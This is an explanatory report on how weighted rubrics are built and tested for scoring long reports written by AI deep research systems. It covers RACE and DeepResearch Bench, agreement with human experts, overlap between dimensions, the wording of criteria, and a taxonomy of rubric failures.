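# Weighted rubrics for scoring long AI-written reports: structure, weights and score aggregation

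## What a weighted rubric is and how its scores are tested

A weighted rubric is a written list of the things a piece of work should do, with a number beside each one that sets how much it counts toward the final score. Teachers have long marked essays this way. AI researchers now use weighted rubrics to score the reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web for a user. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese companies offer such systems, and the people who build or buy them want to know which one writes the best reports. A report of several thousand words has no answer key, so researchers use the rubric instead, and their comparisons are useful only if its scores can be trusted.

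### Two good reports on one request

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. The paper compares two reports written in response to a request for an assessment of Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050. One report forecasts total demand under three scenarios. It finds that demand in 2050 could hold steady if higher spending per person makes up for a smaller elderly population, but warns that the forecast depends on assumptions about income and consumption. The other report divides the market by age, income and living arrangement. For example, older people who live alone may need home care and deliveries, while active retirees may prefer travel and leisure. Both reports address the request, but an investor sizing a fund would probably want the forecast, while a company deciding what to sell would probably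 want the breakdown.

The request leaves much more open than that. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper about a research system for companies, includes an outline for nearly the same question. It has a long list of sub-questions, including how to project the size of each sector over thirty years, how to treat inflation or deflation, how older people's willingness to spend changes, and what a pandemic or a breakthrough in assistive technology would do. No report of readable length can treat all of these in depth, so every writer has to choose which to cover. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that research requests in general have long and diverse answers, and that many different answers are valid. An evaluator therefore cannot compare a report with a model answer and count every difference as an error.

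The easiest approach is to give the report to a *judge*, the person or model that does the scoring, and ask for one overall grade. But if the judge gives both Japan reports 82 out of 100, the investor and the company still do not know which one to read. Wu and colleagues write that a score can summarize a report's quality but does not show which contributions make one report more useful than another.

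Model judges also turn out to be poor at handing out single grades. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, assembled 331 small contests between reports on the same request, 160 of them between two reports and the rest between three or four. They kept the reports in each contest within 10% of one another in length, so that a judge could not simply pick the longer one. When a model graded each report separately, it found the better report of two far less often than when it read both together; the gap averaged 24.8 percentage points. Qwen3-Instruct, a large open model, picked correctly in 52.5% of pairs when it graded separately, and DeepSeek-V3 in 50.6%. The grades bunched on a few round values, most often 80 and 85, and reports of plainly different quality ended up tied. (A tie counted as an error, which pulls these percentages down somewhat.)

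Liu and colleagues then read 52 of the wrong verdicts. In 63.5% of them, the judge had assessed the reports on features unrelated to the rubric behind the answer key. One case concerned whether distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) or reinforcement learning is the better way to improve small models' reasoning. The rubric gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report that explained this received 0.556 of the available credit and the other received 0.333, yet all three judges preferred the lower-scoring one.

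The 63.5% figure needs careful reading because the benchmark's "correct" verdicts came from rubric scores, and human reviewers removed only the contests where their own view completely diverged from the score. The study therefore marked judges down for departing from a rubric they had never seen. This is good evidence that an unguided judge applies different criteria from a detailed rubric, but much weaker evidence that the rubric's criteria are better. The bunching of scores at 80 and 85 is a stronger reason to distrust a single grade, because it does not depend on those verdicts. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), another benchmark for research reports, similarly criticizes naive model judging for giving inconsistent results on tasks where coverage, reasoning, use of evidence and presentation all matter.

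### The parts of a weighted rubric

A *rubric* is a written set of criteria for scoring a piece of work, with rules for turning the judgements into a score. A weighted rubric is a tree with the overall score at the top. The next level down contains the *dimensions*, which are broad aspects of quality such as readability. Each dimension is divided into *criteria*, which are single requirements or qualities. A *node* is any point in the tree, whether a criterion, a dimension or the overall score. In the kind of tree described here, the judge scores only the criteria, which are the leaves of the tree, and the dimension and overall scores are calculated from these scores.

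A small invented tree for the Japan request shows how the weights work. Real trees are larger. For example, Wu and colleagues' rubrics have 20 to 39 criteria per task.

| Dimension and its weight | Criterion | Criterion weight | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 0.6 | Gives the number of people over 65 in each decade | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Coverage, 0.6 | Estimates spending in each main sector | 0.30 | 0.18 |
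| Coverage, 0.6 | Discusses how spending habits may change | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Analysis, 0.4 | States the assumptions behind the forecast | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Analysis, 0.4 | Tests how far the forecast moves when they change | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Analysis, 0.4 | Separates groups of consumers with different needs | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The *dimension weight* is a dimension's share of the overall score, and these weights sum to 1 (here 0.6 and 0.4). The *criterion weight* is a criterion's share of its dimension's score, and these weights sum to 1 within each dimension. A criterion's *global weight* is its share of the overall score, calculated by multiplying the weights on the path from the top of the tree down to that criterion. The population figures have a global weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The statement of assumptions also has a criterion weight of 0.5, but its dimension has a weight of only 0.4, so its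 global weight is 0.20. Criterion weights alone therefore don't show which criteria matter most to the overall score.

A judge scoring the two Japan reports out of 10 on each criterion might give the forecasting report 9 for testing its forecast and 3 for separating groups of consumers, give the other report 3 and 9, and score them equally on everything else. With the weights in the table, the totals would be equal, as they might have been under a single grade, but the scores on individual criteria would show the reader where the reports differ. If some weight were then moved within the analysis dimension, so that testing the forecast had a global weight of 0.15 and separating consumers 0.05, the forecasting report would win by 0.6 of a point, even though neither report had changed. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making a claim about what the person who requested the report needs.

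A *reference report* is a fixed report on the same task that the judge scores alongside the one under evaluation. It isn't an answer key, since a report can differ from it completely and still score higher. It gives the judge something to compare with, because the models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues did much better when they made comparisons.

Rubrics came to AI from education, where examiners distinguish holistic from analytic marking. A holistic marker reads the whole essay and gives it one grade, usually guided by a description of each grade. This is quick, and the marker can reward strengths that nobody thought to list. An analytic marker gives separate marks for qualities such as content, organization and language, then adds them up, often with unequal weights. This takes longer, but students can see where they gained or lost marks, and examination boards can see what two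 markers disagree about. Asking a model for one overall grade is holistic marking, and a weighted rubric is a form of analytic marking.

Researchers who evaluate language models have adopted analytic rubrics. The work that Wu and colleagues cite on multidimensional rubrics and task-specific skills dates from 2023 and 2024, and benchmarks for research reports followed. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark built from real requests to Perplexity's research tool, has a table of thirteen others that shows whether experts wrote their rubrics. According to *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), rubric judgements are increasingly used to choose between models and to build reward data, the examples from which a training process learns what to reward. A badly chosen weight can therefore misrank a current model and also affect how the next one is trained.

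### DeepResearch Bench and RACE

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric method whose published tests are most useful for this report. The benchmark appeared in June 2025 and later at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. It contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. People with doctorates and practitioners with more than five years' experience wrote the tasks in their own fields, and the research team screened them for quality, clarity, authenticity and difficulty.

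*DeepResearch Bench* divides its 100 tasks among fields roughly in proportion to what people asked a chatbot with web search. According to the project page, the team collected 96,147 user queries, kept the 44,019 that called for several rounds of searching and some synthesis, and had a language model sort these by topic. The two largest groups were science and technology, and business and finance. This mix is a sensible basis for a benchmark but not a permanent one, because it reflects what users of one kind of product were asking when the team collected the queries.

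RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation) scores the reports. Its rubric tree has four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. For each task, a model weights these dimensions to suit the request and writes criteria under them, each with its own weight. The judge then scores the report and a reference report on every criterion, and the final score is the report's total relative to the reference's. A separate method, FACT, checks whether the web pages cited in a report support its statements.

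In an example from Liu and colleagues, two reports on how the world's wealthiest governments invest received overall RACE scores of 55.34 and 47.98. The first report scored higher by 8.33 points in comprehensiveness, 7.12 in insight, and between 5 and 6 in each of the other two dimensions. Liu and colleagues say the gap was widest in insight, but their figures show it was widest in comprehensiveness. Readers could not have caught this error from the overall scores alone, which is a small argument for publishing the dimension scores too.

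### The study with human experts

A finer breakdown is of little use if the total ranks reports in an order that knowledgeable readers would reject. To test this, Du and colleagues collected reports from four research agents on each of the 50 Chinese tasks, 200 reports in all. For each task, three annotators with expertise in the domain independently scored the four reports on each of the four dimensions and on overall quality. The instructions contained only basic scoring criteria, because the team wanted the experts to use their own judgement rather than follow the rubric. More than 70 people with master's degrees took part, and nobody handled more than three tasks, so that no individual's taste could dominate.

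An annotator needed about an hour and a half for the four reports on each task, which adds up to 225 hours for the whole study. A model judge running RACE cost 13 cents per query, according to the *DeepResearch Bench* project page. Nobody will pay experts to score every new system on a leaderboard, so a one-time study like this is needed to establish how far the cheaper model judge can replace them.

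The main measure is the *pairwise agreement rate*, which is how often a scoring method and the human experts prefer the same report in a pair. Four reports on each task make six possible pairs, so 50 tasks make 300.

$$\text{pairwise agreement rate} = \frac{\text{pairs on which the method and the experts have the same preference}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

By the published definition, the experts prefer the report in a pair with the higher average of their three overall marks. If report A averages 7.3 and report B averages 6.1, any method that scores A higher by any margin counts as a match. Equal averages count as a tie. The rate depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare methods with quite different scales.

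Agreement on single pairs is also a stricter test than a comparison of averages. Du and colleagues calculated the correlation between the average score a method gave each agent and the average the experts gave it. Even a plain grading prompt, with which the judge reads the request and the report and gives one grade from 0 to 10, reached 98.89% on that measure. The comparison covered only four agents, and a judge's mistakes largely cancel out over 50 tasks. The same prompt does much worse on single pairs, where mistakes do not cancel out.

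| Whose preferences | Pairwise agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Plain grading prompt and the experts | 58.89% |
| Full RACE and the experts | 71.33% |
| The experts with one another | 68.44% |

A coin toss would match the experts on about half the pairs in which they had a preference, so the plain prompt is not far above guessing. This is consistent with the problems Liu and colleagues found with standalone grades from other models. RACE scores 12.44 points higher than the plain prompt, which is about 37 more matches in 300 pairs. This is a large gain, but RACE combines criteria, weights and a reference report, and the figures above don't show how much each contributes.

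More surprisingly, two experts reading the same two reports fail to agree on their order nearly a third of the time. RACE agrees with the experts 2.89 percentage points more often than they agree with each other, a difference of about nine pairs in 300. This doesn't necessarily make RACE a better judge than an expert. An average of three opinions is steadier than any one of them, so if RACE was compared with the experts' average, it could match that average more often than the experts match each other without being the better judge.

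The published definition may be inaccurate, because the reported rates don't fit a total of 300 pairs. A rate of 58.89% would mean 176.67 matching pairs out of 300, which is impossible, but 530 out of 900 gives 58.89% after rounding. The 68.44% also fits a total of 900. The team may have compared each method with the three experts separately, in which case the machine and the humans faced the same test, or they may have averaged three runs of the judge. The safe reading is that RACE agrees with experts about as often as experts agree among themselves.

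The *DeepResearch Bench* project page gives the same three figures. The only later change is in a May 2026 notice in the code repository, which gives agreement between the experts as 68.78%, a difference of about one pair in 300. The notice also announces a replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, RACE's judge model until then, which Google had said it would retire. The team tested three possible successors on the same 200 reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.00% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.33% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.00%.

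Full RACE reached 71.33% with an early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. In the original study, the same method reached only 68.11% with OpenAI's o3. Because changing the judge alone can move the rate by about three points, comparisons between sets of weights need to use the same judge.

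## Choosing the dimensions and arranging the criteria

Anyone building a rubric for a whole benchmark must first decide how much of the rubric the tasks will share. Du and colleagues warn that if a model writes a new rubric from scratch for every request, the criteria can drift far from what the evaluator set out to assess. RACE's four fixed dimensions are meant to prevent this.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, keep far more constant across tasks. Their benchmark has 50 tasks in 13 subjects, and the judge uses the same 101 criteria for every report, whatever its subject. They argue that nobody can be sure a model-written list contains what experts care about most, and point out that when the criteria change from task to task, it is hard to identify a system's general weaknesses.

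A fixed list of criteria can't include anything specific to one task. A criterion about including everything the user requested fits any task, but a judge who doesn't know the subject may not notice what is missing. Experts therefore also wrote guidance for each task, listing what an adequate report on that subject must contain. In a test on 45 reports with five judge models, adding this guidance raised the average pairwise agreement with human experts from 0.76 to 0.84.

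*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent, standardizes much less. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria for 203 tasks, about 20 per task, and each criterion belongs to only one task. The tasks share seven dimensions, but these only guided the experts as they wrote the criteria. The final score is a weighted sum over the criteria, with no intermediate dimension scores.

RACE is a compromise between these designs. Its fixed dimensions let readers compare systems on qualities such as readability across all 100 tasks, while its task-specific criteria direct the judge to the content that matters for each task. The choice of dimensions matters a great deal because a quality outside all four doesn't affect a report's score.

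### What RACE's four dimensions leave out

The definitions below come from the prompts that RACE gives to its models. The weaknesses in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Dimension | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Breadth, depth and relevance of the information | A wrong figure can still count as coverage |
| Insight | Depth, originality, logic and value of the analysis and conclusions | A clever argument may start from a false premise |
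| Instruction following | Whether the report meets all the task's requirements and constraints, accurately and completely | The user may need something that the request doesn't mention |
| Readability | Clear structure, fluent language, effective presentation of data and ease of understanding | An error can be very easy to read |

None of the four dimensions measures whether the report's statements are true. A judge may mark down a mistake it happens to recognize, but it cannot follow the report's sources, because *DeepResearch Bench* removes all citations before scoring. It removes them because long or complicated citation styles can distort the judge's scores.

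FACT, the benchmark's separate citation check, covers part of the gap. A model extracts each statement that cites a web page, removes duplicates, retrieves the page's text and decides whether it supports the statement. *Citation accuracy* is the share of statements that their cited pages support, averaged over tasks. In a test on 100 statements, the model agreed with human judges on 96% of those they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

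The two methods can rate the same system very differently, so a reader who sees only the RACE scores can miss poor citations. Of the 16 systems in *DeepResearch Bench*'s main results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy, 94.04%, and the lowest RACE score, 28.48. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro had a RACE score of 40.22, almost the same as Grok's research agent, but its cited pages supported only 39.36% of its statements.

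A report can cite its sources accurately and still contain factual errors, because a cited web page can be wrong and FACT doesn't check statements that have no citation. So a RACE score is best read as a judgement of how good the report would be if its facts were right.

### Two designs with seven dimensions

The other two benchmarks bring facts and sources into the main score. Their dimensions line up roughly with RACE's as follows.

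| Aspect of the report | RACE | *DEER* | *LIFESEARCH* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and requests | Comprehensiveness; instruction following | Request fulfilment | Information coverage; instruction following; task success |
| Analysis | Insight | Analytical soundness | Reasoning and analysis |
| Presentation | Readability | Structural coherence; format and style | Presentation |
| Facts and sources | None (FACT reports citations separately) | Information integrity; information sufficiency | Factual accuracy; evidence and citation quality |
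| Ethics | None | Ethics and compliance | None |

Han and colleagues derived their dimensions from 80 published standards for research and professional reports in 20 fields. They divide the seven dimensions into 25 subdimensions. Two of the dimensions, information integrity and information sufficiency, get their scores from automated fact-checking. For the other five, a panel broke the subdimensions into 46 requirements and then into the 101 items that the judge scores. (The paper calls the 46 requirements "criteria", but the items are the leaves of the tree.)

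The extra levels specify qualities that RACE's dimensions don't name. For example, request fulfilment has a subdimension for scope, which covers whether a report states what it includes, excludes and assumes. Deep research systems scored particularly low on it. A model writing criteria for RACE might include scope for some tasks and omit it for others.

Han and colleagues also separate coverage from quality. Of the 101 items, 66 concern whether required material appears everywhere it should, and 35 concern how good it is where it appears. Suppose one report states two of the five assumptions behind a forecast and justifies both carefully, while another lists all five without justification. A single score might be the same for both reports, but separate scores would show that the first needs the missing assumptions and the second needs justifications.

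The fact-checking dimensions can change which system comes out ahead. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search averaged 6.99 out of 10 on the five dimensions that the judge scores from the text. OpenAI's deep research agent averaged 6.33. But GPT-5.2 got only 2.11 for information integrity, against 6.97 for the agent, and with all seven dimensions in the average the agent led by 6.50 to 5.89. A rubric with nothing about sources would have preferred the report writer that never looked anything up. (The integrity score does count supported citations, so a system that cannot search starts at a disadvantage.)

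To check facts, a model extracts claims from the whole report, including those without their own citation. If an uncited sentence depends on an earlier sentence that has a source, the model checks it against that source. This covers more of the report than FACT does and costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report, including the judge's scoring.

To check facts, Wang and colleagues instead have experts look up the right answer in advance and write it into the criterion, so the judge only has to check whether the report contains it. About 40% of the criteria name a specific value, event or document. Including the answers makes judging simpler, but the facts can go out of date, and building the benchmark took more than 4,500 hours of human work. Their *task success* dimension is also useful, because a report can recommend a subscription plan, as the user asked, and still not settle whether the plan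 fits the user's budget.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) makes redundancy one of its three main dimensions, alongside quality and factuality, whereas *DEER* and RACE would cover it under writing quality or readability, if at all. Wu and colleagues use five dimensions and choose a judging method for each. Their judge scores each report separately for responsiveness, but mostly compares reports in pairs for reasoning, synthesis and readability. Their main results combine reasoning and synthesis as "insight", so evaluators can have a judge assess two dimensions separately and still report a single score for both.

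### Overlap between dimensions

More dimensions help only if they measure different things. Du and colleagues call their four dimensions "orthogonal", and Liu and colleagues repeated the word in November 2026. Strictly, this would mean a report's score on one dimension gives no information about its scores on the others. But the definitions already overlap, since RACE's prompts list depth under both comprehensiveness and insight.

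The small rubric for the Japan request has the same problem. Its coverage dimension, which corresponds to comprehensiveness, includes a criterion for discussing how spending habits may change, with a global weight of 0.12. Its analysis dimension, which corresponds to insight, includes a criterion for testing how far the forecast moves when the assumptions change, with a global weight of 0.10. Suppose a report would score 8 on everything but leaves out changing habits, so its score on the coverage criterion falls to 2. The report loses 0.12 × 6 = 0.72 points. Spending habits are also one of the main assumptions behind the forecast, so the judge lowers its score on the analysis criterion from 8 to 5, and the report loses another 0.30. The omission lowers the total by 1.02 points, although whoever wrote the coverage criterion would have expected 0.72.

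This may be fair, because the reader has lost a piece of information and also received a weaker forecast. But the written weight no longer shows how much the omission lowers the score.

An example from Wang and colleagues has an even longer chain. They illustrate their seven dimensions with one criterion each for an imaginary choice between two subscription plans. A report that lacks the price of Plan A cannot give both prices (coverage), state that Plan A costs $20 a month (accuracy), name the source of that price (evidence), explain how the lower price supports the recommendation (reasoning), or properly conclude that the plan fits a $25 budget (task success). It could still recommend a plan and put the two plans in a table, so it would fail five of the seven criteria because of one missing fact. Wang and colleagues tell experts to merge repeated checks of the same price, but these five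 criteria check different things that all depend on it.

The dimensions move together closely in Du and colleagues' scores for 16 systems. They don't report correlations between the dimensions, but their scores are enough to calculate them. Comprehensiveness has a correlation of 0.99 with insight, 0.92 with instruction following and 0.82 with readability, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Du and colleagues describe the dimensions as "somewhat decoupled" because OpenAI's research agent beat Google's on instruction following while losing overall. That is very thin evidence, because the margin on instruction following was only 0.09 points (49.27 to 49.18).

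These correlations overstate how much the dimensions overlap. Each score is an average over many tasks, and the systems ranged from small chatbots with a search tool to dedicated research agents. Stronger systems tend to write reports that are better in every way, so scores on different dimensions rise together even if the dimensions measure completely different qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, also warns against reading too much into raw correlations. Better evidence would come from reports on the same task by systems of similar strength.

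Han and colleagues' results allow a slightly fairer comparison. Across their eight systems with web search, request fulfilment correlates at 0.91 with analytical soundness but at −0.05 with information integrity. The same judge scores request fulfilment and analytical soundness from the same text, while the information integrity score comes from checking claims against web pages. Eight systems is a small sample, but the results suggest that a dimension with its own source of evidence adds more than another score based on the same text.

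The judge may also create some of the correlation. In a *halo effect*, a good or bad overall impression pulls separate scores toward one another. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimates this effect after trying to remove the correlation due to real differences in the writers' ability. On one set of essays, the median for model judges was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. So models seem no more prone to the effect than people, at least with essays. However, the estimates depend heavily on how the analyst calibrates them and cannot safely be compared with those from other studies.

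RACE leaves room for a halo because its judge scores every criterion in one response. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends scoring one criterion at a time for this reason. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a milder remedy, in which evaluators must consider only the criteria for the dimension they are scoring, because in practice the dimensions "cannot be fully disentangled". Either approach may reduce the halo, but neither would help the report that lacks the price of Plan A, because its five failures are all real.

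### What a tree adds to a list

Grouping criteria under dimensions can affect which criteria a rubric writer produces and how well a judge applies them. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both effects on 1,500 tasks in *From Structure to Validity*. Half the tasks came from a set of medical questions with physician-written criteria, and half from a more general set with expert-written criteria. The answers are much shorter than research reports, so the results may not fully carry over.

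In the writing test, a model produced criteria from the request alone. For a flat list, it wrote them all at once. For a tree, it first divided overall quality into two to eight branches, then decided whether to split each branch further or keep it as a criterion. Two other models separately checked how many of the experts' criteria each version had recovered. Because a tree needs many model calls, Qian and colleagues also repeated the flat method the same number of times and averaged the results.

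| How the model wrote the criteria | Expert criteria recovered, by DeepSeek's count | By Llama's count |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 52.17% | 42.11% |
| Flat list, repeated | 56.78% | 41.13% |
| Tree | 57.39% | 43.90% |

The tree also produced more valid criteria that weren't on the experts' list (11.46% of its criteria by DeepSeek's count, compared with 9.69% for a single flat list). This makes sense, since a writer who names the branches first is less likely to fill the whole list with criteria from the most obvious one.

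The advantage is small, though. The tree recovered only 0.61 points more than the repeated flat lists by one count and 2.77 more by the other. The control is also weaker than it looks, because averaging gives little credit for a criterion that appears in only one list, while a person with several lists would merge them. A fair test would compare the tree with a merged list without duplicates. Even the tree missed more than 40% of the experts' criteria, so somebody who knows the subject still needs to read the result.

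The test of judging has a neater design. Qian and colleagues started from answers that met every criterion and made small edits so that each answer broke one criterion, several in the same dimension, or several across dimensions. A judge then had to find exactly the broken criteria, with no misses and no false alarms. It worked in one of three ways:

- With the *flat* method, it read each criterion alone.
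- With *routing*, it first decided which branches might contain a problem and then examined only the criteria in those branches.
- With the *full path*, it examined every criterion and also saw the branches above it.

| Judge | Broken criteria | Flat | Routing | Full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One | 26.84% | 26.78% | 30.77% |
| DeepSeek | Several, same dimension | 11.67% | 10.73% | 12.21% |
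| DeepSeek | Several, different dimensions | 23.92% | 16.44% | 28.18% |
| Llama | One | 33.91% | 32.35% | 37.25% |
| Llama | Several, same dimension | 14.17% | 13.73% | 16.46% |
| Llama | Several, different dimensions | 40.60% | 38.45% | 41.94% |

The full path improved accuracy in all six settings, by between 0.54 and 4.26 points, while routing reduced it in all six. If the judge wrongly clears a branch, it skips the criteria inside and misses every problem there. The risk grows when the problems are spread across branches. Suppose a judge correctly flags a faulty branch 90% of the time. If three branches have faults and its decisions are independent, it flags all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time, before it has examined any criteria. This fits the results, since both judges lost the most accuracy when the broken criteria were in different dimensions.

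The full path probably helps because a short criterion can be ambiguous. "Discusses spending" might require figures if it belongs to coverage, or an explanation if it belongs to analysis. To check whether the judges were just benefiting from a longer prompt, Qian and colleagues replaced the real branches with unrelated ones from the same level. The correct path did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 1.99 points. For DeepSeek with one broken criterion, the correct path was 0.13 points better in one sample and 0.27 worse in the other. Qian and colleagues report no flat results for these samples, so it isn't clear how much of the original gain came from the meaning of the path.

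A tree is therefore moderately useful for thinking of criteria and giving the judge context, but the judge should still examine every leaf. RACE's judge already does this, and it also reads an explanation of each criterion and returns the scores grouped by dimension. Qian and colleagues found no consistent benefit from also using the tree to determine how the scores combine.

### Checking a draft structure

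An evaluator can check whether a rubric has too many dimensions by looking, for each pair, for a real report that is strong on one and weak on the other. A long catalogue of facts with no argument is comprehensive but not insightful, so comprehensiveness and insight are worth keeping separate despite their correlation of 0.99. If nobody can find such a report for a pair, the evaluator should probably merge the two dimensions.

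Checking how widely scores vary on each dimension also helps. Across the 16 systems that Han and colleagues tested, ethics scores ranged only from 6.85 to 7.97, while information integrity scores ranged from 1.07 to 6.97. Ethics did little to distinguish the systems in this test, though it may matter a great deal to a user.

A more detailed rubric doesn't always bring more agreement with experts either. When Han and colleagues replaced a single overall grade with dimensions, pairwise agreement with experts rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but adding the 101 items left it at 0.76. The dimensions made the five judge models less consistent with one another. Their reliability (where 1 is perfect agreement) fell from 0.46 to 0.32 and recovered only when the judges received the expert guidance. The items still help diagnose what went wrong in a report, but an evaluator who only wants a ranking could use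 fewer.

To check for overlap, an evaluator can borrow the editing method from Qian and colleagues by deleting one piece of content from a strong report, scoring the report again and noting which criteria's scores fall. If the scores for two criteria fall together whatever is deleted, the criteria probably measure the same thing, and the evaluator should remove one. If the scores fall together only when a shared fact is missing, it may be enough to reword the dependent criterion to assess the quality of the analysis present. *DEER* separates coverage from quality for this purpose.

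Qian and colleagues also look for overlap in the scores. In one experiment, they treated two criteria as redundant if their scores had a correlation above 0.90 across six answers to the same question. Those answers ranged from strong to weak by design, so scores on even unrelated criteria would tend to rise and fall together. A larger set of reports similar to one another in quality would make a better sample. The method also compares only criteria that share a parent. An evaluator using RACE would need to compare criteria across dimensions too, because the Japan report lost points twice under different dimensions.

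The easiest way to spot uneven depth is to read neighbouring criteria side by side. If a report can satisfy one with a sentence but needs a whole chapter for the next, the larger one probably needs splitting. Qian and colleagues stop splitting when a judge can assess a criterion on its own, and they allow at most three levels and 16 criteria. Those limits suit short answers, but a long report may need more levels and criteria.

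Splitting also changes the weights. In a tree, a dimension with a weight of 0.30 gives its criteria an average global weight of 0.10 if there are three of them, but only 0.03 if there are ten. In a flat list, splitting a topic into more criteria can instead give the whole topic too much weight. If an expert writes six criteria about prices with a weight of 0.5 each, and one about the final recommendation with a weight of 1.0, prices count three times as much as the recommendation. Adding up the weights by topic before scoring will reveal this imbalance.

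## Writing the criteria and having a judge score them

The dimensions and the tree determine what each criterion covers, but a judge has to apply its wording. If the wording is vague, two careful judges can give the same report opposite verdicts.

### Rewriting a vague criterion

Sharma and colleagues show how one criterion changed as three people worked on it. The request was about whether social media has done society more good or more harm.

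| Stage | What the report has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Talk about "different stuff like politics" | +1 |
| After a second expert's review | Identify a few key areas that social media affects | +5 |
| After a third expert's changes | Identify at least five areas of society, with mental health, relationships, politics, information and the economy as examples | +5 |

Suppose a report covers mental health, politics and jobs. Under the first draft of the criterion, one judge might pass it because it includes politics, while another might want more "different stuff". Under the next version, they could disagree about whether three areas are "a few". Under the final version, both would fail it.

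Requiring five areas makes the judges agree, but it also changes what the criterion rewards. A report with one sentence under each of five headings now passes, while one that analyses three areas well fails, even though a user who never asked for five areas might prefer it.

The small rubric for the Japan request has a similar problem. Its criterion "Discusses how spending habits may change" has a weak verb, since one judge may count a single sentence as discussion and another may not. A rewrite might be "Names at least two ways in which older people's spending may change by 2050 and explains how each would affect demand". This is clearer, but a report that names two changes and explains neither meets half of it, and the judges have no rule for that case. It is better to split the criterion:

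- Names at least two ways in which older people's spending may change by 2050 (for example, more home care or more travel).
- Explains how at least one of these changes would affect total demand or a particular sector.

The two new criteria should share the old one's weight so that the topic doesn't count for more than before. The writer can then have two judges score a few real reports using the new criteria, and revise any wording that caused the judges to disagree.

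The examples in brackets help a little. Sharma and colleagues had a model judge score reports with and without such examples, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. They measured agreement by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts every possible verdict equally, however rare. With only two verdicts, "satisfied" and "not satisfied", the examples raised agreement by 0.012 to 0.028, depending on which system had written the reports.

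Asking a model to expand the criteria lowered agreement much more than the examples raised it. The instructions called for about 100 words per criterion, with added facts, definitions and examples, and agreement fell by about 0.2 (from 0.760 to 0.564 for Gemini's reports). Sharma and colleagues suspect that the meaning of the criteria drifted. If the annotators had judged the original wording, which seems likely, some of the fall was inevitable, because a judge that correctly applies a stricter criterion will fail reports that the annotators passed. This is a good reason not to let a model try to improve a rubric after experts have approved it, but it doesn't show that models can't write usable criteria from scratch.

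### Experts or a model as the writer

People wrote all 2,593 criteria for the 101 requests in *ResearchRubrics*, with 20 to 43 for each request. One expert drafted the request and its criteria, another sent them back until they were acceptable, and a third made the final changes. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or a little over an hour per criterion. "Expert" here means someone with a strong technical background who is skilled at designing and evaluating tasks, not a specialist in the subject of each request, although the writers chose subjects they knew.

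The best argument for having humans write the criteria is that many important criteria, including about 39% of those in *ResearchRubrics*, concern things the request doesn't mention. For example, a report on a medical treatment should cover side effects even if the user didn't ask about them. A writer who works only from the text of the request can easily miss such criteria.

In RACE, a model writes the criteria from the task and a worked example, so an evaluator can add a new task without paying anyone to write its rubric. The wording tends to be looser, though. The worked example for comprehensiveness uses a task about remote work and commercial property in American cities, and one of its criteria is whether the report "thoroughly examines" trends in remote work. Two judges could easily disagree about a yes/no verdict on that. RACE's judge gives a score from 0 to 10 with another report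 for comparison, so the criterion mainly has to direct the judge to the right material.

Sharma and colleagues criticize *DeepResearch Bench* for relying on models to write both the rubrics and the reference reports, because models then set the standard for other models. They also doubt that human review solves the problem, since a reviewer who starts from a model's draft may stay close to it. Wu and colleagues still had models draft the criteria for *CompareDR* from the rubrics of existing benchmarks, and three reviewers then independently chose to keep, revise or remove each one. All three made the same choice 93% of the time, which could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were anchored to them in the same way.

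*DeepResearch Bench* tested replacing task-specific criteria with fixed ones, such as breadth of coverage and depth of detail. The judge's agreement with the experts fell from 71.33% to 68.33%, a difference of about nine pairs in 300. Fixed criteria still did much better than the plain grading prompt, which reached 58.89%, though the judge using fixed criteria also had a reference report. Task-specific criteria therefore seem to help, but less than one might expect given the effort of writing them. A model wrote the task-specific criteria, so the experiment can't show whether criteria from human experts would have done better.

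### Nine ways to get a rubric wrong

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists common rubric faults in RIFT, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy. Three experts wrote open-ended critiques of 85 rubrics over several rounds, and a model helped group their complaints. The final list has nine failure modes of two main kinds. *Reliability* failures make judges disagree, and *content validity* failures make the rubric measure the wrong thing, even if all the judges agree. The examples in this table are invented for the Japan request.

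| Kind | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: ambiguity | Subjective language, with no explanation of what would count | "The market analysis is comprehensive" |
| Reliability: ambiguity | Ungrounded verification, with no answer, source or procedure for checking a fact | "The population figures are correct" |
| Reliability: atomicity | Non-atomic criterion, which bundles several requirements | "Forecasts demand, lists the risks and recommends an investment" |
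| Content validity: under-specification | Missing criterion | No criterion checks that the forecast reaches 2050 |
| Content validity: over-specification | Rigid criterion, stricter than the request | "Presents exactly three scenarios" |
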